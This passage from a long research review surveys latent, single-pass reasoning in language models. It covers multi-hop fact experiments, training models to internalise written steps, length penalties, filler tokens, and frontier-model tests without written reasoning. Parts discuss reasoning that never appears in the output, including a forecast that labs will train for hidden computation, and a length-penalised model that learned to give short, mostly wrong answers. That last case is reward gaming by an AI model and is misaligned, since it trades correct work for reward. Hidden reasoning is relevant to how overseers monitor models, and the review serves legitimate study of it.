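| 16 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 94.7% |

On 32-operation problems with the question at the end, the larger four-layer model scored 27.3% and the smaller 20-layer model scored 87.4%. Extra width didn't make up for having only four layers. The gains from depth were much smaller beyond eight layers.

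These models wrote out their solutions, so their scores don't measure single-pass reasoning directly, but their planning is relevant. The models almost never calculated a quantity they didn't need. Ye and colleagues could read from the running vector which quantities the answer depended on before the model wrote the first line of its solution. Deeper layers were better at identifying needed quantities several steps away from the question. The team points out that having the model write down its plan as well would reduce the need for depth, and that a single layer might do more than one planning step.

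### More parameters, and sometimes worse results

Adding parameters without changing the data did little in most of these experiments. In the grokking study, larger models needed fewer training steps but still failed on the held-out facts. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-2 designs with up to 770 million parameters needed about as many examples as the smallest one. Karmim and colleagues increased model size from 124 million to 774 million parameters and saw no improvement on people who had appeared only in plain biographies. That is a sixfold range, so it doesn't show what happens in a model a thousand times larger.

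Extra parameters can even hurt performance. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, trained models on a graph of 310,116 real facts, with random numbers in place of the names. They tested the models on facts that weren't in the training data but followed from it. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, A is C's grandfather. The model had to pick the right entity from ten options without being given the rule.

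As the models grew, the error on the training facts fell steadily, but the error on the deduced facts fell at first and then rose again, most clearly after long training. The larger models were overfitting, and they could match the best result if training stopped at the right time. On a fixed set of facts, then, extra size stops helping beyond some point and makes long training riskier, but the finding doesn't mean that large models can't reason.

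The team tried to predict where that point lies from the complexity of the graph, which they measure by its "graph search entropy":

H(G) = N × (log λ + R)

N is the number of entities, log λ reflects how many choices a random walk through the graph has at each step, and R is the average uncertainty about which relation the walk will follow next. For the synthetic graphs, the best model size grew by about 124 parameters for each additional bit of this entropy, or 0.008 bits per parameter. The line fitted to these graphs also predicted a size close to the best one for the real graph. Earlier work found that models can memorise about 2 bits per parameter, but the two figures measure different things, so reasoning doesn't necessarily need 250 times as many parameters as memorisation.

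Long training improved reasoning in the grokking study but made it worse in the larger models here. One likely reason is that Wang, Yue and colleagues gave their model many examples that spelled out which two relations to combine, while Wang, Tan and colleagues' models had to find the rules from a list of facts. In the second study, a larger share of deducible facts in the training data also improved reasoning, although the benefit levelled off. The setups differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

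### Steps or shortcuts

Models trained from scratch can take shortcuts too. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model to solve addition and subtraction problems of up to five steps, such as "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b", without writing out the working. When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the model scored 100%. It also scored 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step ones, although it had never trained on problems that long.

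That model did seem to work step by step. It failed completely when Lin and colleagues let each position attend only to its own equation, but its accuracy quickly recovered when they let each position also attend to the previous equation, where the last result was stored.

They then trained the same kind of model on equations in shuffled order. Its accuracy on five-step problems was only about 40%, and it failed mostly when an equation subtracted a variable. In the example above, c is 6+2−3+4 = 9, and a model can get that answer by adding up the numbers with their signs, without working out a or b. If the second equation is "b=3−a" instead, the correct value of c is −1, and the shortcut fails because the minus sign applies to everything inside a. On five-step problems with no equation of this form, the model scored about 90%. With one such equation it scored 20% or less, and with two, about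 4%. A quarter of the steps in its training data had this form, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the errors.

Large models of the time had the same weakness. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two of the equations subtracted a variable. It was more accurate on nine-step problems without such equations.

The paper's title is stronger than its results support. Lin and colleagues count even the first model's method as a shortcut, because with a fixed order it doesn't have to track which variable is which. But that model did compute and reuse intermediate results, and its accuracy on seven-step problems hardly changed when more equations subtracted a variable. Whether the same architecture learned to work step by step or to skip the steps depended on its training set.

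### Why the results may not carry over to frontier models

The strongest result these experiments share is that which facts a small model can combine depends on its training data. The model's depth limits how many hops it can make in a single pass, and extra width or longer training helps only under some conditions. Frontier models differ from these small networks in data, depth, width and training length all at once. Their training text is far more varied, and outsiders don't know how often a given fact appears in it as part of a chain.

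Natural text may contain too few such chains. Pan and colleagues cite Abramov and colleagues (2025), who found that the ratio of derived to basic facts in real-world data is often too low for grokking, and that adding synthetic derived facts can raise it enough. They also cite evidence that, in large-scale pretraining, grokking happens at different times for different kinds of data. Overall accuracy could then rise smoothly even if the model learned each skill suddenly.

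However, related facts often appear near each other in ordinary documents. Karmim and colleagues say that this might replace explicit two-hop examples, and that their synthetic biographies can't show whether it does. They also argue that more parameters can't supply a missing training signal. That is plausible for an obscure fact that appears only once, but a larger training set would also contain more facts in more roles.

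Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later paper in the series, shows how hard it is to bridge the gap with experiments. It trains models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of general text. In the test, the models are given three people's birth years, told that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Even the largest models don't reliably beat guessing among the three years. The runs show signs of the ability, but these mostly disappear when 500 tokens of unrelated text are added.

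Much larger open models can do this kind of task when the facts are in the prompt, but they still often fail when they have to recall the facts from memory. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with reasoning switched off, correctly answer at least 94% of questions of up to three hops when the prompt contains the facts. From memory, they answer only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops, even though they know every fact.

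These models also had more data and different training from the 8-billion-parameter ones, so it is unclear which change improved their results. A lab could find out by training several large models that differ in only one respect, but each run would cost far more than the GPT-2 experiments.

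## 2023 to 2026: training models to drop their written steps

Yao and colleagues' small model could learn four-hop questions from the answers alone, but only with a huge number of examples or with examples carefully ordered by difficulty. A developer can instead train a model on written steps and then remove them, so that the network has to do the same work internally. This method, called internalisation, is the most direct way to produce single-pass reasoning on purpose.

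### Deleting the steps a few at a time

An early version, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), needed several networks. A teacher learned to write out its steps, and an "emulator" then learned to predict the teacher's internal vectors from the question alone. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced this with a procedure that needs only one model. Their example is 12 × 34, which long multiplication splits into 48 + 360 = 408. They write every number backwards, so that the units come first:

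1. Train the model to write all the steps and then the answer: "8 4 + 0 6 3", then "8 0 4".
2. Delete the first token of the steps, the 8, from the training examples. Continue training, so that the model learns to go straight from the question to "4 + 0 6 3" and the answer.
3. Delete the next token and train again.
4. Repeat until all six tokens have gone and the model goes from the question directly to "8 0 4".

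At every stage, the training loss covers only the text that remains:

loss = −log P(remaining steps, answer | question)

Each deletion therefore adds little to what the model must work out internally. In the real training runs, Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens per pass through the training data. The steps for multiplying two nine-digit numbers are 246 tokens long, so removing them all took about 31 passes.

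The procedure is fragile. Deleting 16 tokens per pass made training fail on seven-digit numbers, and deleting from the end of the steps worked much worse than deleting from the start. The team also had to reset the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, after each deletion. Even then, one nine-digit run succeeded while another failed, although they differed only in their random seed.

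When it worked, the results on multiplication were striking. The table gives accuracy for models that wrote out the steps, models that trained on answers alone, and models that internalised the steps:

| Task | Model | Written steps | Answers alone | Internalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 digits | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 digits | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 × 7 digits | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 0% | 95% |
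| 9 × 9 digits | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% |
| GSM8K | Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 28% | 31% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% |

On nine-digit numbers, the internalised model was one percentage point less accurate than a model that wrote out every step, and ran 11 times as fast. With 11 digits, GPT-2 Small couldn't internalise all the steps, but a version that internalised some of them still scored over 70% and ran four times as fast as writing them all out.

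The steps for GSM8K's school-level maths problems were harder to internalise. Mistral 7B scored 17 points lower than it did with written steps. Phi-3 scored 43 points lower, barely better than when it was trained on answers alone. A stronger model therefore doesn't necessarily internalise more. Deng and colleagues point out that Mistral beat GPT-4, which scored 44% without written steps. But Mistral had trained on hundreds of thousands of similar problems, while GPT-4 had only five examples in its prompt.

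The GSM8K scores are also clearer evidence of single-pass reasoning than the multiplication results, because the answers are typically two tokens long. The answer to a nine-digit multiplication has up to 18 digits, so the model doesn't compute the whole product in one pass, even though it has internalised the intermediate steps.

### Why ordinary training misses the middle digits

The GPT-2 Small model trained only on answers had as many layers as the one that internalised the steps, so a lack of depth can't explain its failure. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in a much smaller network, with two layers and four attention heads per layer. They trained it from scratch on 80,800 examples of four-digit multiplication. When they gradually removed the written steps during training, it got every test problem right. Under ordinary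 training it got about 1% of problems right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct, and a 12-layer network trained the same way did no better.

The difficulty lies in how many parts of the question each digit depends on. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call those of the two factors *a* and *b*. For position *k* of the answer, the calculation is:

running sum at *k* = (sum of all *aᵢ* × *bⱼ* with *i* + *j* = *k*) + carry from position *k* − 1

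Each digit of the answer is the last digit of its column's sum, including any carry, and the rest of that sum carries to the next column. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 with 1 to carry, and the hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten of the sixteen digit products.

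Under ordinary training, the network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four in between. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had settled into a local optimum, where no small change to the weights helps even though a much better solution exists. The internalised network had found that solution. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier token positions, and its second layer retrieved the ones needed.

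They then tested the diagnosis by adding a second training signal. As well as the answer digit, two attention heads in the second layer had to predict the running sum:

total loss = usual loss + λ × error in the running sum

Here λ sets the weight of the extra signal. With this signal, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written steps. This is strong evidence that the network already had enough capacity and lacked only guidance about an intermediate value. The remedy is hard to generalise because the designer must know in advance which intermediate value to supply, which is easy for multiplication but much harder for an arbitrary question.

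*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the diagnosis. It attributes the difficulty to writing the digits in a single line, which puts digits that belong together far apart. It reports that a network with 321 parameters can multiply integers when the digits are laid out on a two-dimensional grid.

Large models have since overcome this obstacle with the digits still in a line. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on four-digit multiplications that they had to answer immediately. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.5% and Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese open model, scored 99.3%, while the slightly older GPT-5.2 scored 33.2%. The results don't show whether the high scores came from size, more practice problems or deliberate internalisation. But Qwen3.5 scored only 18.9%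 on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, so its skill at multiplication doesn't extend to all calculation without written steps.

### What replaces the steps inside the network

Mathematicians use the parity problem as a standard example of a task that is very hard to learn from answers alone. A model receives a row of bits and must output whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. A guess that includes most of the right positions does no better than chance, so its accuracy during training doesn't show that it is close. Written steps solve this by giving the parity of a few positions at a time.

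Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that a simplified transformer can learn parity this way and then give the answer in one pass. The number of training examples it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the input. With 16 secret positions, the steps form a tree that combines the positions into 8 pairs, then 4 results, then 2, then the answer. They also found that removing one level of the tree at a time is faster than removing one step at a time, taking 4 stages instead of 15. The model learns to compute each level in its own layer. The proof holds much of the network fixed and leaves blank tokens where the steps used to be, so it explains why gradual removal can work but doesn't show that it will work in a real language model.

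But the steps don't always end up in successive layers. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on tasks such as keeping a running total modulo 7 over 25 numbers. Training on answers alone failed, but gradually removing the written steps often succeeded with only four layers, and sometimes with one. When they kept the number of parameters roughly fixed, wide networks internalised the steps more often than deep ones, and 25-layer networks did poorly.

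This seems to contradict the small-model experiments in which depth mattered most. But a running total, unlike a chain of remembered facts, is well suited to parallel computation, so the advantage of width probably doesn't extend to chains of facts.

Tsilivis and colleagues also found that as they removed more steps, accuracy fell on sequences whose totals were unlike those in training, even in runs that remained accurate on sequences with familiar totals. They suspect that the network had replaced the step-by-step method with a shortcut. An internalised model can therefore score as well on a benchmark as one that writes out its steps and still be less reliable on unusual questions.

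They also found that training on a single mixture of examples could often replace removing the steps in stages. Some solutions in the mixture had all their steps, some had a few and some had none, and each came with a hint about its length. This result may matter more for large models, because ordinary training text also contains both worked solutions and bare answers. A lab might therefore get some internalisation without planning it, though the evidence so far comes from simple synthetic tasks.

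### Distilling reasoned answers into direct ones

A cruder method removes all the steps at once. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a model work through questions with intermediate text, discarded that text, and trained the model to give the final output directly. The title uses Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow (System 2) and fast (System 1) thinking. The method needs no answer key. According to The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models*, the team at Meta instead filtered the outputs, for example by keeping only consistent answers.

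This worked for some techniques, such as having a model rephrase a question before answering it. It failed for maths problems that call for a chain of thought, and the researchers suspected that some tasks are too complex to answer directly. They may be right, but the failure could also come from removing the steps all at once. Deng and colleagues got much better results on GSM8K with Mistral 7B by removing the steps gradually than by training on answers alone.

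Developers can also combine the two kinds of example. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) tests giving the student model a teacher's full reasoning on hard questions and only a condensed answer on the rest. This can teach a model when to write out its reasoning, which is a different skill from reasoning internally.

### Writing fewer steps, or needing fewer

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, can also shorten reasoning. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the reward in its simplest form:

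- correct answer: 1 − γ × length
- wrong answer: 0

If γ is 0.0001, a correct response of 2,000 tokens earns 0.8 and one of 500 tokens earns 0.95.

Models can often drop much of their long reasoning. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a length penalty cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response from 9,988 tokens to 5,146 across six benchmarks, and accuracy went from 42.3% to 42.6%. A more selective penalty on individual steps cut the average to 4,367 tokens and raised accuracy to 46.5%, though the same training without a length penalty had already raised it to 45.7%.

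Reasoning that is already short can be cut much less before accuracy falls. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) applied a length penalty to a one-billion-parameter Llama model whose GSM8K responses averaged only 78 tokens. After 50 training steps, the average was 29 tokens and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. *ExpThink* (2026) reports an even larger loss when correct but long-winded answers earned no reward. The model learned to write very short, mostly wrong answers and scored 43.6% on a set of competition problems, compared with 82.2% under a milder penalty.

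A model may give shorter responses only because it has dropped repetition and needless checking, not because it needs fewer steps. The direct test is whether training raises its no-CoT accuracy, meaning its accuracy when it can't write any steps. The Llama model seems to have still needed the steps it stopped writing, because its accuracy would not have fallen if it had internalised them.

Such a test has to prevent written reasoning, not just ask the model to leave it out. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in writing when it was supposed to answer directly. They compared direct answers they requested with ones they forced by starting the answer for the model and cutting it off after a few words. For the most accurate of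 their 36 models, a commercial one with its reasoning mode off, a chain of thought added 16.0 points over forced answers but only 2.7 over requested ones, so the requested answers alone would suggest that the model hardly needed written steps.

### Continuous thoughts are extra passes

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", also removes written steps but keeps the extra passes that came with them. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) feed the vector from the network's last layer back in as the next input, without turning it into a token. Each of these "thoughts" is another run through all the layers, so the model has far more serial depth than in a single pass.

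A GPT-2 model scored 34.1% on GSM8K with six such thoughts, compared with 42.9% with written steps, 30.0% with Deng and colleagues' internalisation, and 16.5% when trained on answers alone. Coconut's extra passes therefore added about four points over internalisation, which uses none.

In the same experiments, internalisation beat written steps on logic puzzles that require finding a route through a web of invented categories. The internalised model scored 98.2% and the model with written steps 77.5%. Hao and colleagues found that the model with written steps often committed to a wrong branch early on. So dropping the steps doesn't always reduce accuracy, at least when a model has trained on one narrow kind of puzzle.

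### Larger models and frontier labs

Most of this research used small models. Veselka (2026), in *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding*, puts the upper limit of earlier work at 11 billion parameters and goes up to 32 billion. He trained two open models to list the relevant evidence from a long document before answering a question about it. Then he moved the weights only part of the way from their original values to the trained ones:

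merged weights = original weights + α × (trained weights − original weights)

At α = 0.5, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small still wrote out its evidence on 77% of questions, and its responses averaged 1,637 tokens. At α = 0.25, it stopped writing out evidence and its responses averaged 132 tokens, but the benefit of the training remained. During training, a special token in the prompt marked when the model should reason. Leaving out this token lowered scores on the main benchmark by 2.1 points for Mistral and 3.8 for the larger Qwen model, which suggests that the token still triggered some hidden version of the procedure.

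The result is promising but doesn't establish single-pass reasoning, because some of the reasoning may have moved into the answer. An answer of 132 tokens has room for intermediate steps, and Qwen's answers averaged 250 tokens, compared with 140 for a version trained without the evidence.

Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a still larger model, Qwen3-235B, with filler tokens in place of written steps. On multiplication and nested arithmetic, training raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right but barely improved accuracy on a single attempt. They didn't start from written steps and remove them gradually, as Deng and colleagues did, so their result is only weak evidence of how that procedure would work at this size.

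Researchers at Meta developed both Coconut and the distillation method of Yu and colleagues, so at least one large AI company has studied how to train models to reason without writing out their steps. Publishing these methods doesn't show that Meta uses them in its products. Baherwani and colleagues expect frontier labs to train for hidden computation, partly because it would make answers cheaper to serve and partly because competitors couldn't copy reasoning that never appears in the output. Their forecast is based on incentives and isn't evidence that any particular released model got its single-pass ability this way.

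## Winter 2025 to 2026: frontier models improve at answering at once

Outsiders can't see how a lab trained its models, but they can test how well those models answer without written steps. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, ran such a test with maths problems in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). At the start of January, he ran a similar test with chains of facts.

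### Competition maths without written working

The maths set has 907 problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American competition for middle-school pupils, and most of the rest from little-known Hungarian contests. Many need only basic algebra and some arithmetic. One asks in how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105). Greenblatt showed each model ten solved examples and told it to reply with the number alone. He also tried stating the problem five times before the model answered:

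| Model | Problem stated once | Problem stated five times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 20.9% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% | 53.7% |

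Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, solved 90.6% of the problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. It still solved half as many without writing any reasoning.

Models may have memorised the answers to competition problems. Greenblatt first tried better-known sets, including past papers from the AIME, a selective American high-school contest. Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of those problems at once, and its success did not depend on their difficulty. A model working out the answers would do worse on harder problems, so he discarded those sets. On the 907 problems he kept, success fell smoothly as difficulty rose. That rules out wholesale memorisation, though he accepts that the models may have seen some of the problems, or very similar ones, in training.

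### Turning accuracy into minutes

A score of 45% means little by itself, because it depends on how many hard problems the set contains. Greenblatt therefore also reports a no-CoT time horizon, the human working time of problems that a model solves half the time without written reasoning. He took the method from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, who developed it at the evaluation group METR for models that can write and use tools. It fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

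chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the problem, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success are (*h* / *t*)^β.

Suppose a model solves 80% of one-minute problems, 50% of four-minute problems and 20% of sixteen-minute problems. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, then even, then 1 to 4. Each time the problems get four times as long, the odds fall by a factor of four, so β is 1. The odds are even at four minutes, so *h* is 4. The curve predicts success on 67% of two-minute problems. Real results rarely fall exactly on a curve, so the software finds the *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

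Greenblatt estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at about 3.5 minutes. When he stated each problem five times, the model solved about half of those rated at three to four minutes.

The human times are the weak point of this estimate. Kwa and colleagues had timed people on 148 of their 169 tasks, whereas Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME. If such students need twice as long as Opus 4.5 estimated, the horizon is seven minutes, and if they need half as long, it is under two. Even people are poor at such estimates. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 80% of its researchers' estimates for software tasks fall within a factor of four of the true length. Using hundreds of problems reduces the effect of random errors, but not of a bias that the estimates share.

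It is also somewhat circular to test Opus 4.5 on problems it rated itself. It might give short times to the problems it happens to find easy, which would make the curve look cleaner than it is. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because on the contaminated sets its ratings were unrelated to its success.

Comparing two models on the same problems is safer than quoting either model's horizon in minutes, because a shared bias affects both. But the way the curve is fitted can give a model a shorter horizon for strictly better results. When METR altered the results of a later model, Opus 4.6, so that it passed every software task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve can cross 50% at a longer task length.

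The same proportional increase in human time may not always add the same difficulty for a model either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's software tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Raising a model's horizon on these tasks from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If difficulty in maths were similarly flat over that range, a horizon of 3.5 minutes would fall within it. Opus 4.5's success rate falls smoothly as maths problems get longer, which suggests that difficulty isn't flat there, at least over the first few minutes, but nobody seems to have checked longer problems in the same way.

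### Chains of facts

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) uses questions built from facts that models already know. A two-hop example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's leading model, answered the three-hop question correctly.

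The best results came when the prompt also contained filler tokens, in this case a count from 1 to 300 after the question:

| Model | 2 hops, no filler | 2 hops, with filler | 3 hops, no filler | 3 hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 managed only 9.7% and 3.9% under whichever prompt suited it best. At four hops, every model scored at or near chance.

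Greenblatt took several steps to stop models from getting the answers without making the hops. He joined facts that have no natural connection, so a single document is unlikely to contain both. Each type of question has many possible answers, and always giving the most common one would score under 5%. The same holds for the intermediate values. He also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", because a model may treat that almost as another name for Andrew Johnson, which would remove a hop.

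Few of the failures came from missing knowledge. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full chains when it could reason in writing.

Unlike Yang, Kassner and colleagues, Greenblatt didn't search a collection of documents for subjects and answers that appear together. His questions are so contrived that the omission matters less, but they come from a small number of templates. They are also of a kind that was hard for earlier models. Most of the chains run through a number, and in the 2024 test GPT-4o rarely gave the right answer when the link was a year.

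Hidden reasoning is an extra risk for the Gemini scores, because Google doesn't let users switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply, capped the length at 20 tokens and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the results at slightly less than 10%. The near-chance score on four-hop questions supports his estimate, since the model should have solved many of those too if it had been writing out its steps.

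Something other than a shortage of layers seems to stop models at four hops. When Greenblatt put a table of the possible facts for each hop in the prompt, and repeated the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. It had enough depth to look up four facts in the text, but it couldn't manage four hops when it also had to recall the facts from memory. This matches the gap that *ImplicitHop* found in open models.

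### When the older model wins

Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5 on the fact chains, although Anthropic released Opus 4 about six months earlier. Opus 4.5 did better on the maths problems, scoring 45.2% to Opus 4's 37.0%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes the model as better at reasoning and mathematics than its predecessors, which matches the maths results but not the results on two-hop recall.

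When a reader asked Greenblatt about the reversal, the reply was that Opus 4.5 costs a third as much, "so maybe it's just a smaller model". The price cut is real, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. A smaller model would plausibly be worse at chaining remembered facts. It can't simply have forgotten them, given its 99.7% on single steps, but a fact that a model can produce when asked directly may still be too weakly stored to serve in the middle of a chain. Familiarity certainly matters for Opus 4, which rose from 31% to 52% when Greenblatt used only better-known facts. (Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53% on the same questions, perhaps because it is unusually good at remembering who won awards.)

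Price is weak evidence of size, however, because a lab can also cut prices when its hardware improves or it faces more competition. Anthropic may also have given Opus 4.5 more reinforcement learning on maths and code, which would raise its maths score without improving its recall of Nobel prizes.

Release date is a poor proxy for single-pass ability. Among Anthropic's Opus models, newer releases tend to score higher on maths but lower on fact chains. Release date is an even worse proxy when comparing models from different labs. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, got the same maths score as Claude Sonnet 3.5, released in June 2024.

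Progress can also be sudden. Baherwani and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored 23.2% on nested arithmetic with five to seven operations, while GPT-5.5, released within months of it, scored 99.8%. Until then, OpenAI's models had been well behind Anthropic's and Google's on this kind of test. A developer can generate unlimited arithmetic problems, so targeted training could explain the jump, and GPT-5.5 may not have improved as much at anything else.

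### Tokens with no content

Counting from 1 to 300 helps, which is odd because the count contains nothing about Tesla or radon. Tests in 2023 found no general benefit from such filler. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that replaced the written reasoning with strings of "..." tokens, up to the length of the longest chain of thought. Kshitij Sachan ran similar tests for *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens*. Models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did as well when they answered straight away.

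Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can at least learn to use such tokens. They gave a small four-layer model a list of two-digit numbers, such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and asked whether any three of them add up to zero in both columns, ignoring carries. 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0. The model can use one dot between the question and answer to add 05 and 75, and another to add 75 and 22. A later layer can then check each sum for a third number that completes it. On lists of twelve numbers, the model scored 100% with dots and 66%, which is close to guessing, without them.

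The model learned this only when half of its training examples spelled out the pair sums, in a layout where no sum depended on another. When the team trained it on dots alone, it did no better than a model without dots. Training it on written solutions in which each step depended on the last also failed in eight of nine runs. Ordinary text contains far more of these dependent steps than independent ones, so large models seemed unlikely to learn this by themselves.

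By 2025, some models did better at maths when the prompt included filler text. In Greenblatt's test, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.2% to 49.0% when the filler was a count to 30, and to 51.0% with a count to 300. The choice of filler made almost no difference, as dots gave 50% and Latin placeholder text 51%. When Greenblatt's prompt promised filler but didn't include it, the score was only 45.8%, so the explanation of the filler wasn't responsible for the gain. Too much filler can lower the score, as Opus 4 scored 44.0% with a count to 300 but 40.6% with a count to 3,000.

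Repeating the problem helps about as much as filler, and usually more for weaker models. Qwen3-235B gained 4.2 points from repeats and 1.1 from counting. One likely reason is that information in a transformer flows only forwards. The model processes the opening words of a problem before it reaches the question at the end, but it can use the whole first copy when processing every word of the second.

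GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gained nothing from either. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude Opus 3, from early 2024. Greenblatt thinks models cross some threshold of ability, after which repeats multiply their time horizon by about 1.3, whatever it was before. Baherwani and colleagues found nearly the same effect for Opus 4.5 on nested arithmetic. Its score rose from 45.8% to 57.0% in their test and from 46.8% to 58.7% in Greenblatt's. But several of the 13 models they tried gained on only one of the two tasks, and GLM-5, a Chinese open model, gained on neither.

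### Parallel work, and its limits

Since filler adds positions but no layers, it ought to help most when a question splits into parts that don't depend on each other.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for those parts inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They asked the models for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, 74 + 6. The first number was most readable at the early filler tokens and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the question wrong, both numbers were usually still present but the sum was missing.

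The models also rely on what they store in the filler. In a simpler task with one remembered fact, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored vectors for the filler from one question into another. The answer to the first question rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

Their largest gain, though, came on a task that looks serial: solving a set of equations where each value depends on the one before. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61%. The intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as without filler, but were spread over more positions. So the chain already fitted within the model's depth, and the filler probably made each step more reliable. That would also explain why 300 filler numbers help with three hops but not with four.

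Greenblatt's own comparisons support the same conclusion. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps, and he set two test questions. The first asks for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died (92 + 76), two facts that a model can look up at the same time. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right 128 times out of 128. The second asks which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6, so lead). Here the model needs the sum before it can look up the element. Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 never got it right.

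The pattern held in Greenblatt's larger sets of similar questions. Opus 4.5 scored 86% at adding two facts, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, Opus 4.5 scored 7% and Gemini 3 Pro 36%. Two models can therefore be about equally good at recalling facts in parallel but differ widely when they must take one more step that depends on the result.

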